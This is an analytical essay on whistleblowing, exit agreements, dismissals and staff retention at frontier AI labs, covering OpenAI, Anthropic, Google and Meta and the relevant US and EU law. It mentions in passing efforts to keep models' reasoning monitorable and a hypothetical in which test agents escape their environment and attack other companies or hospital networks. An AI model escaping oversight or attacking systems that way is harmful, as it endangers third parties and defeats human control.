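Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to enforce a ban on criticizing the company. It asked them to sign a release, a contract giving up any legal claims against OpenAI. The release included a non-disparagement clause with no end date and barred them from disclosing the agreement. If they did not sign within 60 days, separate equity documents allowed OpenAI to cancel their vested shares, which they had already earned.

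OpenAI could also apply pressure in a less obvious way, by excluding former employees from share sales. Because the company was private, staff could usually sell their shares only when it organised a sale. Former employees who were left out would keep their shares but might not be able to sell them for years.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same day that Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned the month before, had refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares to keep his right to warn the public. Anyone who signed would have broken the agreement by describing it, which helps explain why outsiders learned of it so late.

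Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling shares, but said he had not known about it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

A few days later Vox published company documents from April 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested shares. Altman approved this power by signing, though he may not have known about it, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI never used the power, but the threat of losing shares could still have kept staff silent.

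OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for not changing the language sooner. Former employees still could not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, so someone released from the clause could criticise its safety testing but not publish the test results.

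That July, a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, challenged OpenAI's staff agreements. Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024), a Norwegian summary of a Reuters story, reports the complainants' claim that the agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators and made them give up their federal right to whistleblower rewards. Companies can restrict some of what former staff tell newspapers, but SEC rules forbid them to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint. Reuters got the complaint letter through Senator Chuck Grassley, who said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers. He has since led the main attempt to change federal law.

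### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, but all four current OpenAI employees withheld theirs. Three eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

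The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line that NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quoted. The companies had little obligation to tell governments what they knew about their systems, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill this gap, but ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories. They therefore asked AI companies to accept four principles:

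- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
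- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. An employee who loses an argument about a product could easily decide that the internal channel has failed, and the company would then have to tolerate a leak. The signatories tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether the channel was adequate or had failed.

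OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety and security committee. The company had already withdrawn the agreements targeted by the first principle, but its hotline fell well short of the second principle, which would have connected employees to regulators and independent experts. OpenAI did not commit to the fourth principle.

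### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI says it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang over confidential information. The October 2026 dispute over the three did not involve exit agreements, and they were free to criticise OpenAI and did so openly. The fullest account of the events leading up to it is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a later Wall Street Journal report.

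All three had campaigned to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes before it answers. In the summer of 2026, researchers at several companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sending it to him.

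Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

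On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

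The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October. The Wall Street Journal first reported them that day, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said then that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, but did not name them. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI answered it on X the next day.

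The two sides gave very different accounts.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Balesni said OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported. | It denied that it had fired them for raising concerns or speaking out. |
| The rules | Korbak and colleagues wrote that they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. | It said they had broken "clear policies" and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. |
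| Korbak | He said OpenAI told him, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. | It said the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. |
| Balesni | He said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he kept his managers informed. | It said the company had not approved Signal, but that using Signal was not the only reason for the firings. |
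| Wang | She said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. | It told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. |
| The leak | All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside. Greenblatt denied being The Information's source. | It investigated them over the leak but did not publicly name them as its source. |

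Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that he used Signal, or that Wang still had access to the executive's inbox. OpenAI also said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring outside safety assessors into the company, keep models monitorable and let staff talk openly with independent researchers.

The main question is what else OpenAI found. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quoted the company as saying its investigation had uncovered a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which employers have good legal reasons to do. But the researchers say it never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. Korbak and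 colleagues also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

Outsiders can't check what the Signal messages contained. If the messages have disappeared, OpenAI may not be able to check them all either, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but a company looking for a leak would still find them suspicious.

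Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI tolerated the same behaviour from employees who had not criticised it. How it treated those employees would be some of the best available evidence of its motive. If dozens of people discussed their work on Signal and OpenAI dismissed only three prominent critics, its explanation would look weak. The accusation of retaliation would be much harder to support if OpenAI had dismissed less outspoken people for similar conduct.

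### Why a dismissal can silence other people

A chilling effect is self-censorship by people who fear being punished as someone else was, and even a fair punishment can cause one. OpenAI may have had overwhelming evidence against the three, but their colleagues saw only that three well-known safety advocates had talked to outside researchers and then lost their jobs. Employees who don't know which act broke the rules have a reason to avoid anything similar, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have.

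Staff have more reason to stay silent when a company is secretive about why it fired someone. If the company publishes proof that the person sold secrets, other employees know what to avoid, but if it cites only a breach of trust, they have to guess. Korbak and colleagues argued that if conduct that was normal last month can suddenly get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

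Mowshowitz thought the firings would discourage people from speaking out, whatever the truth about them. He accepted that OpenAI might have legitimate reasons not to explain them, but pointed out that its promises of openness were weak evidence because it would have made them whether or not it meant them. He wanted the company to show that criticism was safe through actions that required some sacrifice, and to publish clear rules on working with outside organisations. The letter had also included a request for such rules, and Korbak was still asking for them when the Wall Street Journal published its later report.

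OpenAI's earlier dismissal of another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, adds to the suspicion. The company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. In his case OpenAI did say which act it objected to, but Mowshowitz thought the explanation made the company look worse.

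So far the evidence that the 2026 dismissals silenced anyone is thin. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. He is probably in touch with people who would know, but he is also a party to the dispute, and nobody has published accounts from the colleagues themselves. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quoted Wang's worry that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", but that was a prediction. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the firings. They may have been afraid, or they may have thought that colleagues' employment disputes were none of their business.

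Some evidence suggests that staff still speak up. OpenAI said that "spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen there every day, although employees who argue freely in meetings could still be afraid to talk to METR. By late November, more than two dozen sources had talked to Axios about the dangers of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the firings had not stopped people from talking to reporters. But these sources spoke anonymously, while Korbak and Balesni had criticised OpenAI under their own names.

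OpenAI's internal records, such as the number of safety concerns staff raised each month before and after October, would provide better evidence. But a fall could mean that employees were frightened or that the company had fixed some of the problems. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, shows that a dismissal can also provoke people to speak. In late 2020 Google's managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to colleagues. In December Google told her it accepted her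 resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper had not met the company's publication standard.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a petition calling on the company to explain its decision and commit to academic freedom. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google. But Gebru did not return, and the employees who signed were only about 2 per cent of a workforce of some 135,000. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Gebru's team, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

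As at OpenAI, the company and the researcher disagreed about the reason for the departure, and Google gave a breach of confidentiality as its official reason for dismissing a critic. But Gebru and her co-authors published their paper in 2021, so anyone could read it and judge whether Google had been right to object. Outsiders have nothing similar to help them judge OpenAI's accusation.

### What the law protects in late 2026

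In the United States, whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues note that no single federal statute covers whistleblowers at private companies. Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but the act that protects them does not cover employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. Most state laws also cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's goes further.

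California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for frontier labs. It protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

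These employees can take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A lab may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

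SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR and Redwood are not among them. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he talked to METR, the law would probably not protect him on the basis of those conversations alone. It might protect him for complaints to his managers if he believed that the danger was large enough. The definition of who qualifies for protection could also exclude many people who build the models. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so a court might decide that managing safety risks was not part of his job.

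Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover much more. It would protect current and former staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and if the company retaliated they could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not taken it to mean that people must wait for a catastrophe before they speak.

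Such a standard would require the employee to reasonably believe there was a specific danger. A report that a particular model had escaped a test environment might qualify, but a complaint that "AI is moving too fast" probably would not. These limits address the objection companies might raise, that the standard is vague and would protect employees who simply disagree with a product decision.

But the bill is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. His office later announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original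 bill by unanimous consent. This is quick, but one senator can block it, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explained in its account of several other bills that failed that week. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Unless the bill passes by the end of the year, it will expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, which may help, since several Democrats co-sponsored the bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Democrats had not yet settled what they would do about AI.

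Congress could also weaken existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI systems, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

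The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They must reasonably believe that their information is true and concerns a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. They can report to the company or to a public authority. They can also go public if they reported first and nobody took proper action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive is more generous than SB 53, but most frontier lab employees work in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London, also outside the EU.

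### An example: a lawful decision that looks dangerous

Suppose a safety tester at a large lab in California learns that executives plan to run a cybersecurity test without live monitoring, because setting it up would delay a release by two weeks. No law specifically requires live monitoring. She thinks the agents in the test could escape the test environment and attack other companies.

Her first step is to email the executive in charge of the test. If she expects the agents to steal some passwords and cause a few million dollars' worth of damage, the harm is too small for SB 53 to protect her, and the lab could fire her for the email without breaking that law. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and even an employee who had predicted it accurately might not have met the law's threshold for harm.

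If the logs of an earlier test show that agents tried to get into hospital networks, she can reasonably believe that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. The law then protects her email to the executive and a report to the attorney general, even if she turns out to be wrong. It does not protect a message to METR, an interview with a journalist or a post on X. If she shares the logs in any of these ways, the lab can probably dismiss her for breaching confidentiality, however serious the danger.

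Her position would be different if the lab had promised live monitoring in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large labs to follow their own frameworks, so the decision would be unlawful, and she could report it to the attorney general regardless of how much damage it was likely to cause. A lab that replaces a firm commitment with a general aim therefore also reduces what its staff can safely report.

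Under Grassley's bill she would have to show that she reasonably believed the test posed a substantial and specific danger, but she would not need to predict 50 casualties or find a broken promise. Agents breaking into other companies' systems might well qualify as such a danger. The bill would not protect a post on X either. If she worked in the lab's Paris office, she could argue that running the test unmonitored defeats the purpose of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. She could then report it to an authority, and go public if the danger was imminent.

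Even when the law protects an employee who reports a safety concern, she may have to lose her job before she can use that protection. She would then sue and try to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, while the lab argued that she had mishandled sensitive information. The case could take years, and she would normally lose her unvested shares on the day she left.

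## Morale, recruitment and retention

Managers who aren't persuaded by arguments about safety may still care about losing good people. If a lab's reputation for safety suffers, its staff might become unhappy, recruits might ask for more money, and its best researchers might leave. Research on other workplaces gives some support to each of these predictions, but less than safety advocates might hope.

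### Why unhappy staff often stay

Morale is how people feel about their work and employer, including whether they trust their leaders and are willing to do more than they have to. Companies usually measure it with anonymous surveys, which frontier labs rarely publish. A retention rate is the share of employees at one date who still work there at a stated later date. If 88 of the 100 people who work at a lab in January are still there a year later, its one-year retention rate is 88 per cent, however many people it has hired since.

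Retention is an unreliable measure of morale. A researcher who no longer believes what the chief executive says about safety may stay because her shares have yet to vest, she likes her team, or she hopes to influence the next release. A contented colleague may leave to start a company. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about −0.2 between job satisfaction and quitting, which means that differences in satisfaction account for about 4 per cent of the variation in who leaves.

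Broken promises affect morale through the psychological contract, the organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau's term for what employees believe their employer has promised them, whether or not it is written down. Employees can believe a promise is stronger than its written terms. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, cites a longtime critic of Anthropic who said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast". The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause, it could say that it had followed its own rules, but employees who had believed the pledge was binding could still feel cheated.

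*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders have misled people and quietly retreated from safety commitments. The critic advises employees and potential recruits to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab. Someone who takes that advice has less to be disappointed about later, but also less reason to join.

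*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) combined 51 studies of employees who thought their employer had broken its promises. Breach had a correlation of about −0.5 with job satisfaction, −0.4 with commitment to the organisation and 0.4 with the intention to leave. Its correlation with job performance was weaker, at about −0.2, and it had no reliable relationship with actual departures.

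Few of the studies followed people long enough to see who left, so they may have missed a real effect on departures. Most also relied on surveys in which the same person reported both the broken promise and their mood. This can exaggerate the link, because unhappy people may be quicker to decide that their employer has let them down. Still, it makes sense that broken promises would affect trust more than departures, since leaving also depends on having somewhere better to go.

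After a lab breaks a safety promise, its staff may start putting in less effort before any of them quit. This could matter more in safety work than elsewhere, because when a red-teamer reports that she found nothing, her manager can't easily tell whether she tried for a week or gave up after an afternoon.

### Experiments on mission, pay and effort

Employers with attractive missions also differ from others in many other ways, so surveys can't show whether people choose them for the mission. Several economists and management researchers have therefore hired people for real, short-term jobs and randomly varied what they told each person about the employer.

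In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Vanessa Burbano (2016) advertised work on two online marketplaces where freelancers say how much they want to be paid. Freelancers who also read about the employer's charitable activities asked for less money for the same job, and the best performers were willing to give up the most.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*. When they advertised the work as socially useful, 25 per cent more people applied, about the increase they would have expected from raising wages by 36 per cent. The workers this attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes, though the productivity estimates come from just over 110 workers and so are not very precise.

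A mission can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), hired more than 1,500 people online and told some of them that the company gave money to charity. The number who shirked their main task was 24 per cent higher among those told about the donations. The researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which doing good in one way makes people feel entitled to behave badly in another. Someone at a lab famous for its caution might feel similarly entitled to skip a tedious check.

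Burbano's *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021) found that workers who disagreed with their employer's position on a divisive political issue became less motivated, while those who agreed didn't become noticeably more so. Many AI engineers think fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. A chief executive who talks about extinction every week may lose some of them without getting more work from those who share the concern.

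Paying people for their output can also make up for much of the effort lost when they don't share an organisation's mission. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, had students prepare letters for one of the two American presidential campaigns of 2012. Students working for the candidate they preferred produced 72 per cent more than those working for the one they opposed. Paying students for each letter instead of a flat wage removed most of this difference.

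These workers were very different from a researcher who earns millions of dollars a year. They did simple tasks for a few hours or weeks and had no career or shares at stake. Most of the experiments also tested the effect of an employer adding a good cause, whereas a lab that signals that safety matters less is taking one away.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists with PhDs had received from different employers. Companies that let researchers publish their work offered roughly a quarter less pay. Scientists evidently give up a good deal of pay for things they value, and some AI researchers presumably do the same to work at a lab they consider responsible.

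But a discount of a quarter, or even a half, is small compared with the differences in pay at the top of the AI industry. A researcher willing to halve his salary for a better mission would still prefer a rival's offer of five times as much. On the other hand, someone who already has $50 million may care little about another $50 million, so the mission can decide where they work. The experiments can't show which of these effects is larger, because none of them randomly varied AI researchers' wealth.

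### How long people stay at the labs

The best-known comparison of retention at the labs comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers using public information such as online professional profiles. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) reported that Anthropic still employed 80 per cent of its new employees two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind.

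Anthropic's reputation may partly explain this. Jacob Coxon moved there from OpenAI because he thought it took safety more seriously, and he won't have been the only one. But Anthropic was also growing faster, so it had more jobs to offer, and its shares were rising quickly. OpenAI had far more employees, so more people would have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than back even if staff at both were equally keen to switch. Google DeepMind kept nearly as many people as Anthropic without making safety so central to its recruiting, though its contracts reportedly barred some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year.

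Normal turnover is unlikely to fully explain the departures of OpenAI's safety researchers, nearly half of whom left in the first eight months of 2024 by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate. By SignalFire's figures, OpenAI lost a third of its new employees over two years, which at a steady rate would be about an eighth in eight months. The safety researchers therefore left three or four times as fast. The comparison is rough, since SignalFire followed new recruits and Kokotajlo's estimate covers a group of only about 30.

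Fewer numbers are available for 2026, and most are about Anthropic. Andrew Benson of Hill.com, which tracks private shares, said very few people had been leaving the company, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian report based on CNN's. He thought people were staying for the money, because they could see how fast the company was growing and knew what leaving would cost them. He didn't mention safety, and he gave no retention rate to compare with SignalFire's 80 per cent.

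The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The short tenure is mostly a result of rapid hiring, not of people leaving. If a company doubles in size in nine months and nobody leaves, half its staff will have been there for nine months or less. Anthropic has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its employees must have arrived since then. Most of them haven't been there long enough to be counted in a two-year retention rate.

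Retention rates also don't show why people left. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon left the AI industry altogether, but a retention rate counts that departure the same as a move to a rival that pays twice as much. To say how many people left because of their lab's safety work, researchers would need to know where they went, what they gave up and what they thought of that work.

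### Meta tries to buy a team

In the summer of 2025, after Meta's latest models had disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg was personally recruiting researchers from rivals for a new superintelligence laboratory. In June Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta staff that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few very senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus.

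Within weeks Meta had hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI. One of them, Lucas Beyer, said publicly that he and two colleagues had not received $100 million for signing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay.

Altman then told employees that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. But in August OpenAI reportedly gave special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The bonuses suggest that Altman was not sure the mission would be enough to keep them.

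Dario Amodei said Meta was trying to buy something money couldn't buy, "alignment with the mission". He said many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and some had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg. Anthropic would not match individual offers because it paid people at the same level on the same scale, and he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said the best he could hope for at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic he could affect the future of humanity.

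All three men had an interest in saying this, and their staff were listening. The refusals are still informative, since people who turn down tens of millions of dollars must want something else. But they may have wanted Anthropic's shares, which were about to become much more valuable. They may also have doubted that Meta could build a leading model, which is not an ethical objection.

Some people reversed their decisions to join Meta or turn it down. At least two researchers returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Andrew Tulloch, a founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta a couple of months later.

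Altman's word "mercenaries" was also unfair to some of the people who left. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, moved there from OpenAI that summer and later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Accepting Meta's pay evidently didn't stop him from worrying about the same things as people at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's staff become rich

Anthropic has the opposite problem to Meta's, because it attracted people with a mission and then made them rich. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep employees who are truly committed to that mission. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cited an Axios report that Anthropic was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that he had answered honestly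 that he would not be happy.

It is a good question because it asks candidates to imagine making a sacrifice for the mission. But they can give the right answer without making one, and the question is now public. Fore also reported that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on interview coaching. A coach who knows the question can teach someone in an hour to sound committed to the mission, so the anonymous candidate's honesty may have put him at a disadvantage.

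Anthropic still pays very well, even if its reputation for safety lets it pay less than it otherwise would, as Burbano's experiment might suggest. In August it was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. By November the range was $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

When Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October, it told investors that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, and it listed failure to keep key staff among the risks to the business. In the same document the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also disclosed that concern about catastrophic risks from AI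 existed even "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These passages suggest that Anthropic's staff are hard to replace and that some are worried about what it is making, so an investor could reasonably conclude that a careless decision about safety might drive away people the company needs.

Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would issue employees, other than the founders, an unusual class of shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but no right to any money. Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, which should favour those who care most about the mission. He was less impressed by the rest of the document. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for a grand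 mission while sounding like a normal company, and was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. The average is misleading because a few people own so much. Hill.com's estimates, which Antena 3 reported, suggest that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and 96 per cent held at least $1 million. On those estimates, a typical employee would have had around $10 million.

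The listing's effect on retention depends on when someone joined. Benson pointed out that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 had probably done much better financially than a senior one who joined in early 2026. Early employees have had longer to vest, so they can best afford to leave. More of them probably also came for the mission, because Anthropic was smaller then and its shares were a riskier bet. Recent recruits could already see how valuable the company had become when they joined, and they still have unvested shares to wait for. The listing could therefore make it easier for the most committed employees to leave, while the others have a financial reason to stay.

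Employees who no longer need a salary won't necessarily leave. They can stay for the work alone and be less afraid of annoying a manager. But Anthropic was already having trouble with its culture. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described tension involving effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks to do the most good, and employees hoping to profit from the listing. She also reported "an acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it. The split could make recruitment harder, since that movement has supplied many of the people who want to work on AI safety.

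### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

OpenAI employees made the largest resignation threat in the industry's history in support of Sam Altman, a chief executive whom many safety advocates distrust. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, employees had published a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Greg Brockman. About 500 people had signed it that morning, and the number soon rose to more than 700 of roughly 770 staff. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

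OpenAI employees' support for Sam Altman after the board fired him in November 2023 is weak evidence that AI researchers tolerate leaders who care too little about safety. The board had not told staff that the dispute was about safety, and perhaps it wasn't. According to OpenAI's summary of a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors at the time, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Employees didn't know this when they backed him, so they can't have decided that it was unimportant.

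Many of the employees who signed the letter were probably loyal to Altman, who had hired them and led the company to its success with ChatGPT. They asked for him by name, and Mira Murati signed even though the board had first chosen her to replace him. But loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from fear of him. Toner said some employees had been afraid to oppose him because he had retaliated against people before. Business Insider later reported that some of those who signed had felt pressure from colleagues and that few wanted to work for Microsoft.

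Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft promised to match the pay of anyone who joined it, which made the employees' threat to leave believable and limited the pay they risked by making it. An employee who had planned to buy a house with the proceeds might sign without being greedy, and might also honestly believe that signing was best for the mission.

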